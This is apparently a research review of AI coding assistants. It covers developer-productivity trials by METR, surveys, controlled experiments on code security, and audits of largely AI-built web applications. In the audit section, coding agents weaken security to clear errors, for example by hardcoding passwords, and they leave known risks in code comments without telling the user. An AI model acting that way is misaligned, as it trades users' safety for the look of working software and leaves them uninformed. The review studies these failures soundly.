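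A safety researcher who codes poorly may know exactly what to measure but not notice some of the decisions that affect the measurement. An agent asked to "test whether the model can find the flag" still has to choose a scorer, set the number of attempts and decide what happens when a run times out. Many of these choices look like coding details, and users leave most execution decisions to the agent. The researcher could ask the agent to list, in plain English, every choice that might change a score, and then check the scores against answers graded by hand. The hand grading matters more because the agent's list may be incomplete.

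Some basic computer science would probably help the researcher too, even if they never learned to read code well. The Zurich students who knew more computer science got better results using only prompts. In Anthropic's data, most of the benefit came from moving from novice to intermediate. If the same is true of safety tooling, the researcher and the engineer would each gain more from learning the basics of the other's field than from going deeper into their own, though none of these studies tested that.

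For a simple question-and-answer evaluation, a careful safety researcher working alone with an agent is probably a better choice than an engineer who doesn't understand what the test should measure. If the model can run commands, someone also needs to check that the sandbox is secure, which they can't tell from the scores.

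## How much faster experienced developers work

For people who can already program, an assistant matters mainly if it saves them time. In the best-known test, a trial from early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They are probably faster now with today's agents, perhaps much faster, but nobody has a good estimate of how much. The effect has become harder to measure, partly because some developers will no longer work without AI.

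### The 2025 trial

METR ran the trial, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The 16 developers in the trial had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects were mature and averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed tasks that the project needed, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

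The coin was flipped for each task rather than for each developer, so the same developer worked both with and without AI. This made differences in skill between developers matter much less, and a trial with only 16 people could still give a usable result.

Setting the tasks before randomly assigning them also made the comparison more reliable. Some earlier studies had counted lines of code or pull requests, which AI can increase without getting more work done. In this trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines per hour of forecast work and still took longer. The measured time included any changes that reviewers asked for, so a quick draft that needed a lot of repair didn't count as fast. The developers reported their own times, but most also recorded their screens.

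The 19% slowdown has a wide confidence interval, from 2% to 39%. The raw averages showed a larger slowdown of 34%, but the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder according to the developers' forecasts, and the 19% figure adjusts for that.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they could judge fairly well which tasks would take longer, but they misjudged the effect of AI. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine learning specialists 38%.

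Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it where it didn't help. They also knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complicated, which made the AI perform worse. The AI also lacked the unwritten knowledge the developers had built up over years.

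The last reason was that the AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. In the screen recordings, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when AI was available, but they spent the time they saved prompting the AI and checking its output.

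The trial was too small to show how much each reason contributed, but it gave evidence against some simpler explanations, such as developers struggling with an unfamiliar editor or ignoring the AI when they could use it. Some developers said working with AI took less effort, which might explain why it felt faster.

Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings or later models. They thought AI might already greatly speed up work on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

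### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and more people. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, working on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
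| 10 who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

In METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%", the minus sign means that tasks took less time, not more. Both new intervals include zero, so the data are also compatible with no speed-up.

METR doesn't trust these estimates, mainly because of selection bias: the developers and tasks in the study differed systematically from those left out. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

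One developer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Those tasks would have shown a 90% time saving, but they never entered the data. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most, and METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. One developer didn't complete any of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Some developers ran agents in the background while working on something else, so it was unclear how much of that time to count toward the task.

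METR believes developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much faster. The selection seems not to have affected most developers and tasks, which limits the bias for the typical developer but does little to limit it for the heaviest users of AI, whom the experiment was most likely to miss. This kind of trial will get harder to run as assistants improve, since people will be less willing to work without them.

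### Evidence from late 2026

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, avoided the problem of missing tasks by giving every participant the same job. They had eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

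Everyone in the pilot used AI, so it measured the gain from a better model rather than the whole gain from AI. If Opus 4.6 didn't slow people down, then Fable 5 made them at least about 1.8 times as fast as they would have been without AI. But the pilot covered only one task, which was unusually easy to score because anyone can time a script.

METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, has also estimated how much faster the whole company is making progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR tentatively guesses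 that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

These figures measure how fast models improve, which could differ greatly from how fast developers code. An engineer might write code ten times faster but wait just as long for training runs to finish. Some of the progress could also come from agents working with little human help.

Outsiders can't fully check the estimate either, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could instead support one sudden jump and otherwise no change in pace. Still, if AI is responsible for even half of the acceleration, it is hard to believe that it slows down Anthropic's engineers.

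Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI, though the company's *When AI builds itself* says this "almost certainly" overstates the real gain in productivity. According to METR's *Notes*, METR researcher Thomas Kwa argues that the figure still implies that coding agents make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive.

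Kwa's argument uses a standard economic model in which a researcher divides time between coding and other work. As METR (2026) sets it out, the overall gain is

U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here β is the share of time that coding took before AI, g is how many times faster coding has become, and σ is how easily extra code can replace other work. When σ is close to 1, the formula reduces to g^β. A researcher who used to spend a third of their time on coding, and now codes eight times faster, would be twice as productive overall. If extra code can't replace other work at all (σ = 0), the same researcher would be only about 1.4 times as productive, because the other two thirds of the job take as long as before.

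The eightfold figure is the weak point. In the model, more code counts as more output, but AI can write longer code for the same job, as it did in the 2025 trial. Kwa's result is therefore a reasonable argument, rather than a measurement, that the gain is large.

### Self-reported speed

Most estimates of how much AI speeds people up are self-reported. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers and other technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked instead how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

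The two can differ because people with AI take on jobs they would otherwise skip. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week. That is much faster, but it adds little to a project that didn't need a dashboard.

Even the answers about value may be too high. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, midway through the period when METR's trial found that developers were slower with it. The two groups were different people doing different work, so both results could be right. But METR also looked closely at seven respondents who reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them, and is confident that both overstated the gain.

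METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have corrected for a real bias or overcorrected. Only about 2% of the people contacted by email replied, so those who answered may also differ from those who didn't.

AI companies have used such answers in their safety documents. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because people answer such questions badly. Redwood Research raised similar doubts about another Anthropic survey in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and asked what the question had been and how long people had spent answering it.

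The same caution applies to a generalist who says that an assistant cut the work on an evaluation from two weeks to a day. The two weeks are a guess about how long the work would have taken without the assistant. In the 2025 trial, developers guessed wrong about AI's effect even on projects they had worked on for years.

### Do beginners gain more than specialists?

Beginners work more slowly without an assistant, so they have more time to save. Becker and colleagues note that earlier research on several kinds of work tends to find larger gains for less experienced people. One of the programming trials they cite found a 56% speed-up, but the task was highly favourable to an assistant, because developers had to write a very basic web server that passed tests they could see.

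Knowing the particular code may matter more than general experience. A developer who has maintained a project for years often knows which file to open and what to change, while a newcomer first has to find the file. For the experienced maintainer, explaining the job to an assistant and checking its answer can take longer than doing it. This fits the 2025 trial, where the slowdown was larger on familiar tasks, though that comparison used only part of a small sample. Assistants don't always save time on unfamiliar code either. The engineers in Shen and Tamkin's study had never used Trio, and an assistant saved them almost no time.

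Complete beginners often wouldn't finish without help, so it makes more sense to compare what people can produce than how fast they work. By that measure, beginners seem to gain a lot. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, for example, the novices matched the experts' accuracy.

Some of a beginner's speed also comes from skipping work. The developers in the 2025 trial rejected more than half of what the AI suggested, and other people then reviewed most of their changes. A beginner who accepts the first version that runs will finish sooner but may keep faults that a specialist would have taken the time to remove. Code from later agents still needs this work, since METR found in March 2026 that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written changes that passed their tests.

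Specialists may benefit more from the newest agents. Someone who can quickly tell good code from bad can supervise several agents at once, as some developers in METR's follow-up did, while a beginner may struggle to check even one. So beginners probably gain more in what they can build, but specialists may gain more in correct work per hour. The trials that compared the two groups didn't measure that.

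In safety tooling, a small new evaluation resembles the fresh projects on which Becker and colleagues thought AI might help a lot even in 2025. A change to a large shared framework such as Inspect is closer to the work in their trial. Someone who doesn't know the framework may produce such a change quickly but leave most of the checking to its maintainers.

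## Security experiments with and without an assistant

Speed is a poor measure of security, because a program can do what its owner wants and still have vulnerabilities. Several experiments have tested security directly by giving only some participants an assistant, then searching everyone's code for vulnerabilities. In the best-known experiment, participants with an assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident in it. Later experiments mostly found little difference between the groups, but both often wrote insecure code.

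### The early experiments

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, tested Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. Two thirds of the 47 participants were undergraduates, and the rest were graduate students or professionals. The researchers randomly assigned 33 people to work with the assistant and 14 to work without it, and let everyone search the web. Participants had up to two hours for a set of short tasks, each with a well-known security pitfall. Two researchers graded the answers by hand.

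| Task | Secure with the assistant | Secure without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a message (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message with a secret key (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write out a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

These figures count answers without a security mistake, including some that didn't fully work.

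The assistant misled people on the file task, which required a program to open files in a folder called "/safedir" and refuse all others. Codex's code often checked only whether the requested path began with "/safedir". Such a path can still lead outside the folder, either by using two dots to move up a level or by going through a link that points elsewhere. People who got this right either already knew to find the file's real location first or found the advice online. An evaluation author who wants to restrict a model to one folder also needs to check the real location.

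In the signing task, one participant fixed an error in the assistant's code, wrote tests that checked only whether the signing worked, and submitted an insecure answer after they passed.

The evidence of harm is weaker than the table suggests. The control group had 14 people, so each person counts for seven percentage points. When Perry and colleagues pooled the tasks and adjusted for people's backgrounds, the effect narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.056). In the same analysis, no single task showed a significant effect after they corrected for testing several tasks.

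The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the database task, where the risk was SQL injection, an attack that involves typing database commands into an ordinary input field. The text gives the share of the control group who wrote vulnerable code as 7% (one person), but the table implies 21% (three people). If it was three, the difference from the assisted group's 36% could easily be due to chance.

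Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, found less cause for concern. They gave 58 students two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C, a language in which small mistakes in handling memory can cause serious vulnerabilities. Half the students had a less powerful version of Codex that suggested code as they typed. Three researchers then spent 66 person-hours reading all the programs, without knowing which group each came from.

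The usual summary is that assistance raised severe bugs by no more than 10%. That figure is the largest increase the researchers would tolerate, chosen much as a drug trial sets a limit on side effects, and not an increase they measured. They tested whether the data could rule out anything worse. They could rule it out for functions that compiled, meaning the computer could turn them into a running program (p = 0.04), but narrowly couldn't for functions that also passed basic tests (p = 0.06).

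Whether the assistant helped depends on how one counts bugs. Assisted students had fewer severe bugs per line of code, but they wrote more lines (281 on average, compared with 248). Per working function, they had slightly more severe bugs (2.24, compared with 2.14). Within the assisted group, people wrote 60% of the code and introduced 63% of the bugs, so the assistant's code was about as buggy as their own.

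Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2024), in *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, tested GitHub's Copilot, an assistant then based on Codex. Their 25 participants, mostly graduate students, each solved one C problem with Copilot and another without it. One program had to sign a user in, and the other had to carry out transactions listed in a file. The researchers told everyone to write secure code and scored each working solution by how many weaknesses on a fixed list it avoided.

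On the sign-in problem, the median score was 82 out of 100 with or without Copilot. On the harder transaction problem, it was 54 with Copilot and 42 without, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). The average scores differed by less than seven points, which is less than one weakness out of twelve. Asare and colleagues propose that people under pressure stop thinking about security, while Copilot's suggestions stay about as secure as before. They formed this explanation after seeing the results, and only 18 working solutions are relevant to it.

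### Why the results differ

These results conflict less than their summaries suggest. All three experiments included C, and none found that an assistant made C code clearly less secure overall. The apparent harm was in Perry's Python and JavaScript tasks, which often depended on one piece of security knowledge, such as which library to trust. People without an assistant had to look this up, and some found the safe method that way. Perry and colleagues suspect that people with the assistant searched less.

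People writing C make many memory mistakes even without an assistant. The students in Sandoval's study often forgot to check whether a pointer, which holds a location in memory, was empty. An assistant that makes the same mistakes as its users won't change the total number of mistakes much.

The assistants and time limits also differed. The assistant in Sandoval's study suggested a few lines at a time, and the students had two weeks to reconsider them. Perry's participants could copy a whole answer from a separate window and had two hours in total.

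The results also depend on the choice of measure. Perry's table counts answers with no mistakes, so one added mistake can turn a success into a failure, while on Asare's scale the same mistake would lower the score by only eight or nine points. All three experiments were also small enough to miss a moderate effect in either direction.

### Professionals using security interfaces

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, July 2026) tested 44 professional freelance developers with at least a year's experience of Java. Each developer did two tasks involving security interfaces, which are ready-made code for things like encryption and login that is safe only if the programmer sets it up correctly. They did one task with Copilot and the other without AI. Copilot ran GPT-4o, a newer model, though not a current one. The developers were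 told that the researchers would assess the security of their code.

The easier task was to open a secure connection to a server. Everyone got it working, in an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without it. The harder task was to let a desktop program read the number of unread messages in a user's Gmail account, with the user's permission. Copilot raised the number who got this working from 10 out of 22 to 20 out of 22.

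None of the programs was fully secure, with or without Copilot. In the connection task, no program checked that the server's certificate matched the server's name, so an attacker with a certificate for another server could intercept the traffic. Nineteen people without Copilot and 18 with it used an outdated encryption standard or didn't specify a version. The researchers counted both as mistakes, although leaving the version out is only potentially unsafe. In the Gmail task, every program they reviewed lacked the same three standard protections.

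Nobody passed under either condition, so the overall pass rate couldn't have shown any harm from Copilot. The counts of individual mistakes could have shown harm, but they barely differed, and if anything Copilot users made slightly fewer mistakes. For example, two people without Copilot sent login data over an unencrypted connection, and nobody with it did.

Copilot's main effect was to increase the number of insecure programs that worked. Without Copilot, more than half of the Gmail programs didn't run properly, and an insecure program that doesn't run can't do much damage. An assistant can therefore increase the amount of vulnerable software people use without changing how secure each working program is.

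Asking for a security review helped with some mistakes. Mousavi and colleagues returned to 38 saved conversations and asked Copilot to improve the code "based on security best practices". In the connection task, it fixed 13 of the 14 problems with encryption versions but only 42% of the missing name checks. In the Gmail task, it advised storing passwords and similar secrets more safely but didn't mention the three missing protections. The request is worth making, but code could still be insecure even if this version of Copilot found no problems in it.

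### Novices and experienced developers

In *GitHub Copilot and Code Security* (2026), Zare and Assal compared novice and experienced developers with and without Copilot. Copilot generally had no effect on the security of either group's code, according to Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026) in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software With and Without AI*.

This is the most direct evidence on whether inexperience makes an assistant more dangerous, and it suggests that inexperience doesn't. The novices' code could still have been insecure despite the finding of "no effect". Novice developers also differ from people who can't program at all, who would have no code of their own to compare with the assistant's.

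Security knowledge may matter more than years of programming. In Perry's database task, participants without security experience copied 25% of the assistant's outputs into their code, compared with 7% for those with security experience. The gap was similar in the encryption task but almost absent in the signing and file tasks.

In a survey of 105 developers, Kudriavtseva and colleagues found that novices tended to feel they were better at secure coding with AI, while advanced developers tended to feel they were worse. Both groups may be mistaken if Zare and Assal are right that Copilot changes little.

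### False confidence

On every task in Perry's study, participants with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than participants without it rated theirs. Among those who got the encryption task wrong, the average security rating was 3.5 out of 5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it.

People who trusted the assistant less tended to write more secure code. In the file task, those with secure answers rated their trust in it at 1.5 on average, and those with insecure answers at 4.0. People who know about security probably both trust the assistant less and write better code, so this doesn't show that distrust makes code safer. But 87% of the secure answers differed substantially from anything the assistant had produced, so simply accepting its code rarely led to a secure answer.

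The professionals in Mousavi's study were overconfident with or without AI. After each task, they said whether they agreed that they had solved it securely. Few disagreed, although none of the programs was fully secure.

| Task | Said it was insecure, without Copilot | Said it was insecure, with Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Secure connection | 3 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Gmail | 5 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Copilot users recognised the problem less often, but the difference wasn't significant. In Asare's experiment, Copilot users were more confident about the harder problem, but they also scored somewhat higher, so their extra confidence may have been partly justified.

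Together, these results are good evidence that people overestimate the security of their code. The evidence that assistants cause this is weaker and comes mainly from Perry's experiment.

The students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment could partly tell when they didn't understand their code, but that ability may not help much with security. People who try to explain a function they don't understand notice that they can't, but nothing similar alerts them when a function is insecure. The participant in Perry's study who saw every test pass had no obvious reason to doubt the code.

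### From writing to reviewing

*From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) examines when developers think about security. The researchers interviewed 15 professional engineers and watched 14 of them work with Gemini CLI, a coding agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each engineer chose to build a feature, set up a project or fix a bug. The instructions didn't mention security, but each task had security implications.

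Bappy and colleagues conclude that with agents, engineers think about security when reviewing code rather than when writing it. A programmer who writes a login function by hand has to decide, line by line, what to trust, while an engineer who asks an agent for the function describes what it should do and considers security afterwards, if time allows. One engineer admitted they had become "lazy with AI tools" and no longer read every line.

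Most of the 14 engineers didn't mention security in their first prompt (the paper gives both 12 and 14 as the number who didn't), even though they had just been interviewed about it. Only two caught a security problem that the task hadn't pointed out. One noticed that the agent's code took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit someone else's profile by changing a number. The other asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and it raised a kind of attack he hadn't considered.

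The two engineers came from different experience groups, and Bappy and colleagues found no sign that experience predicted who would catch problems, though 14 people are too few to rule out a link. The study had no control group, so the engineers might have missed just as much when writing code by hand. One participant said he was satisfied with the output for the study but wouldn't be in his job.

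If security thinking does move to the review, people who can't read code can't do it. They also no longer make the small decisions that might prompt a question about security. Glas, Nirschl and colleagues argue in *Insecure by design?* that less experienced developers often accept code because it works, since they don't know what else to look for. The paper reviews earlier research and doesn't test this claim, but the claim fits how Perry's participants behaved.

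Non-experts can still use the second engineer's method, since asking whether any security concerns remain takes no programming skill, though acting on the answer may require some.

### What a fair comparison needs

To find out whether AI makes code less secure, researchers need to know how secure the code would have been without it. A count of vulnerabilities in applications that people built with AI doesn't provide that comparison on its own. Baumann and colleagues found more scanner warnings in agent-written code than in code written by people, but the agents and the people were doing different tasks, so this difference alone can't show whether AI made the code less secure.

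*How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans to LLM-generated Code* (Egli and Balebako, 2026) sets out rules for these comparisons. People and models should get the same task and instructions, and their code should run in the same environment and go through the same automated checks. The people should be about as skilled as the model, so researchers shouldn't, for example, compare a strong model with beginners. Researchers should also confirm that code works before they assess its security.

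Earlier comparisons have broken these rules. In one that Egli and Balebako criticise, a single person wrote all the human code. In another, the models received descriptions taken from finished human programs, which arguably made their task different from the humans'.

Egli and Balebako's own trial run shows how hard it is to get a good human baseline. They had five OpenAI models attempt 13 Python exercises 60 times each and compared the results with solutions from the web. The human solutions all worked, and many came from high-ranking entrants in a programming contest. Only 67% of the models' attempts gave the right answer. Egli and Balebako acknowledge that the human sample wasn't typical and draw no conclusion about whether people or models write safer code.

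The trial run suggested that the choice of task matters a great deal. The exercise was a better predictor of correct code than the model was. The few security warnings also clustered by exercise, and people and models tended to make the same mistakes. The result of a comparison based on one or two tasks can therefore reverse depending on which tasks are chosen, which may partly explain why the early experiments disagree.

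Using the same scanner on everyone's code is fair only if the scanner finds vulnerabilities. Asare and colleagues tried a widely used one, and it missed every vulnerability in their test samples. Sandoval's and Mousavi's teams also rejected automated tools and read the code by hand. Egli and Balebako prefer automated checks because anyone can repeat them, but a scanner that misses nearly everything will make any two groups' code look equally secure. Having people read a sample of the code without knowing who wrote it would show how much the scanner misses.

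Checking security only in programs that work can make an assistant look worse than it is. In Mousavi's Gmail task, nearly everyone with Copilot produced a working program, but fewer than half of the people without it did. If the people who succeeded without Copilot were the more capable developers, comparing only working programs would compare them with almost everyone who had Copilot. Researchers can avoid this by also reporting how many people in each group produced code that was both working and secure.

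Egli and Balebako's rules don't cover incentives, which should also be the same. If a model's instructions ask for secure code, people should get the same request, enough time to act on it and some reward for doing so. The developers in Mousavi's study knew the researchers would judge security, but their fee didn't depend on it. A contractor who could lose a client over a break-in might have checked more carefully, with or without AI.

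### Current agents and people who can't program

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to work with or without a current coding agent. Perry, Sandoval and Asare tested tools based on Codex, and Mousavi used a version of Copilot that ran GPT-4o. Bappy's engineers used an agent, but it was an older one, and the study had no control group. The agents of late 2026 can look up a library's documentation, run a scanner and test their own code for known attacks, so they might avoid many of the mistakes in Perry's tasks. But they might not do these things if the user never mentions security, which matters most for non-experts.

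The experiments also left out people who can't program. Perry and colleagues screened out anyone who couldn't interpret a simple loop, Sandoval recruited computer science students, and Asare and Mousavi required at least a year of experience in the language they used. The results therefore describe people who could have written some version of the program themselves.

A control group without an assistant makes little sense for complete beginners, because most of them would have no program to check. It would be more useful to compare their assisted work with what they would otherwise have used, such as an existing tool or a program from a hired developer. Another option is to give everyone the same agent and randomly give half of them a security checklist, which would show whether a little guidance can make up for missing knowledge.

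In safety tooling, secure code matters most for sandboxes and other tools that a model can attack. Even among Perry's participants who had web access and no assistant, only 29% wrote a secure version of the file check. A generalist with an agent should use an established sandbox instead of having the agent write one, and ask a security specialist to check its settings.

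## Security audits of applications built mostly by AI

Security audits examine finished applications that people have already put online, where other people's data may be at risk, whereas controlled experiments use short tasks that researchers choose. In a 2026 audit of 200 web applications written mostly by AI, 90% had at least one vulnerability that the researchers judged exploitable. The audit had no matching set of human-written applications, so it doesn't show how much of the insecurity is due to AI.

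### How the audit worked

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, searched the code-hosting site GitHub for traces left by Claude Code and by Lovable, a service that builds web applications from descriptions in ordinary English. They removed tutorials, undocumented projects and very small or very large ones, then kept only projects in which AI had made the first commit and more than 85% of all commits and lines. That left 10,517 applications. Many coding agents label their commits, but where there was no label, the researchers relied on the style of the commit message, such as emoji and tidy bullet points, so they probably misjudged some projects.

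Almost all of these were web applications, and 1,170 of those were online. The researchers picked 200 at random. Two coding agents audited each one twice, with a different set of security instructions each time.

| Stage | Reports remaining |
|---|---|
| Four AI audits of each application | 9,353 |
| A model merged duplicates and removed reports that nobody could act on | 1,934 |
| An agent traced each fault and tried a harmless attack on the live site | 1,513 |
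| Two researchers confirmed that the fault was exploitable | 1,471 |

The researchers rejected only 42 of the 1,513 reports that reached them. The agents may have filtered the reports well, or the researchers may have tended to agree with an agent's report they had just read. The two reviewers agreed closely with each other, but both had read the same reports.

The paper's main results report 1,471 vulnerabilities, with 90% of applications affected and 77% of vulnerabilities critical or high in severity. Its conclusion instead gives 1,186, 91% and 66%, which seem to be left over from an earlier version.

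### What the auditors found

The 180 applications with vulnerabilities had a median of seven each. Even projects with up to 2,000 lines of code averaged two vulnerabilities. Larger applications had more, and nearly half of the audited applications had over 20,000 lines, compared with about a tenth of the full collection. A typical vibe-coded project may therefore have fewer vulnerabilities than the audited ones.

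The most common problem was broken access control, which lets people see or change things they shouldn't. It accounted for 36% of the vulnerabilities and affected three quarters of the applications.

Palmer (2025), in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, describes a well-known flaw he found in March 2025 in applications built with Lovable. These applications run mostly in the visitor's browser, which requests data from a remote database. Visitors can change those requests, so the database needs rules about which rows each person may read or change. Many Lovable applications didn't have adequate rules, so a stranger could request a whole table of users without logging in. Palmer's scan found 303 exposed addresses across 170 projects, according to Superblocks' *Lovable Vulnerability Explained*.

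INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's entry on the flaw, gives it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The US government's entry, NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), marks it as disputed because Lovable holds each customer responsible for protecting their own application's data. This policy might be reasonable for professionals, but customers who can't code may not know that the database needs rules.

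In the audit by Deng and colleagues, 83% of the access control faults were in server-side code, where a builder won't notice them by clicking through the pages as an ordinary user.

The next two categories were cryptographic failures, which often meant exposed passwords or keys, and injection, in which an application treats a stranger's input as code or commands. Together with broken access control, they made up 74% of the vulnerabilities.

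### Eight ways the agents went wrong

Two of the researchers read the code, its comments and its change history to find out why each vulnerability arose. They grouped the causes into eight failure modes, under three broader kinds of defect.

| Defect | What went wrong | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The agent added a protection in some places but not others | 185 |
| Memory | The agent never replaced a temporary shortcut | 102 |
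| Objective | The design suited a demonstration, not real use | 237 |
| Objective | The agent weakened security to fix an error | 213 |
| Knowledge | The code broke a security rule that nobody had stated | 646 |
| Knowledge | The user didn't carry out a step left to them | 68 |
| Knowledge | The instructions themselves were insecure | 11 |
| Knowledge | The code relied on something that doesn't exist | 9 |

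Memory defects arise when an agent loses track of a security task. In one application, the sign-in code contained a note to add a password check once the database could store passwords. Nobody added the check, so anyone who knew a user's email address could log in as that user.

Objective defects arise when an agent puts visible results ahead of security. When one application's login service stopped working, the agent worked around the failure by writing an email address and password directly into the code. Login worked again, but the code was public, so anyone could read the password.

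Knowledge defects arise when neither the agent nor the user recognises a security requirement. For example, one user asked for a web page that displayed data from another service. The page displayed the data as requested, but the application put it directly into the page, so an attacker who could change the data could run their own code in a visitor's browser.

These causes are partly guesswork because a missing check usually leaves no trace, though a temporary shortcut often leaves a comment and a workaround may show up in the history. In some of the 646 cases classified as unstated rules, the agent may have known the rule earlier and forgotten it.

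### Better prompts, models and harnesses

Deng and colleagues then tested whether an agent would make the same mistakes again. They took 15 vulnerabilities from three applications, restored the code to its state before each one appeared, and asked Claude Code to build the same feature. The baseline used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a request worded as a non-expert might write it. They changed one thing at a time and ran every version three times, for 360 runs in total.

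| Change from the baseline | Vulnerability returned (out of 45 runs) |
|---|---|
| None | 18 (40%) |
| Security instructions added to the harness | 10 (22%) |
| Smaller model (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 18 (40%) |
| Larger model (Claude Opus 4.7) | 15 (33%) |
| Asked for well-structured code | 15 (33%) |
| Asked for code ready for production | 6 (13%) |
| Asked the agent to review its changes | 8 (18%) |
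| Professional wording with technical details | 25 (56%) |

A few extra words helped more than a better model did. The larger model's overall advantage was three runs out of 45, which could easily be chance. It did much better on knowledge defects, where the vulnerability returned in 2 of 15 runs, compared with 9 for the smaller model, but worse on objective defects, where it returned in 10 runs, compared with 6. This makes some sense, because a model with more security knowledge can still use the quickest way to make a feature work.

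Professionally worded instructions made security worse. The researchers think the agent followed these more detailed instructions more literally and used less of its own judgement about security.

The experiment is too small to give a reliable ranking. The researchers chose vulnerabilities they could reproduce, and they took each kind of defect from a single application, so apparent differences between defects could be due to the applications. The benefit of asking for production-ready code is large enough to take seriously, but its size may differ in other projects.

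In 32% of the runs where a vulnerability returned, the agent's own record showed that it had recognised the danger. It often left a warning in a code comment instead of fixing the problem, and a user who doesn't read the code won't see that warning. Asking the agent to list every known risk in its final message would at least put the warnings where the user might read them.

### Four hundred applications with and without security instructions

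*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) tested a longer security instruction on whole applications. The 100 specifications ranged from a page that greets a visitor by name to platforms with several kinds of user. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI each built two applications from every specification, one from the original text and one with an added paragraph requiring particular security protections, such as securely stored passwords and checks that users could act only on their own records. The same scanners then examined all 400 applications.

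| Measure | Without the paragraph | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per application, Claude Code | 20.2 | 13.2 |
| Findings per application, Codex | 20.0 | 13.8 |
| High-severity findings in the applications' own code | 103 | 54 |
| High-severity warnings about outside packages | 198 | 344 |
| Outside packages per application, Claude Code | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Outside packages per application, Codex | 3.0 | 6.5 |

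The paragraph cut findings by 35% (95% confidence interval 29% to 40%) after adjustment for tool, language and complexity. The reduction was about 40% for simpler applications and closer to 30% for complex ones, though that difference is uncertain.

The paragraph also roughly doubled the number of packages (ready-made code from other people). The agents seem to have read some requirements as features to build. In 38 comparable pairs whose specifications mentioned no users or accounts, 36 of the applications built with the paragraph included a login or session package, compared with 17 of those built without it.

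The number of warnings about packages rose with the number of packages, but the number of warnings per package didn't. Among applications built with the paragraph, all 67 that used certain packages for passwords, sessions or databases had high-severity warnings, while the 12 that used only alternatives had none. Naming suitable packages in the prompt might avoid most of these warnings. But Andročec made this comparison after seeing the results, and only 12 applications used just the alternatives.

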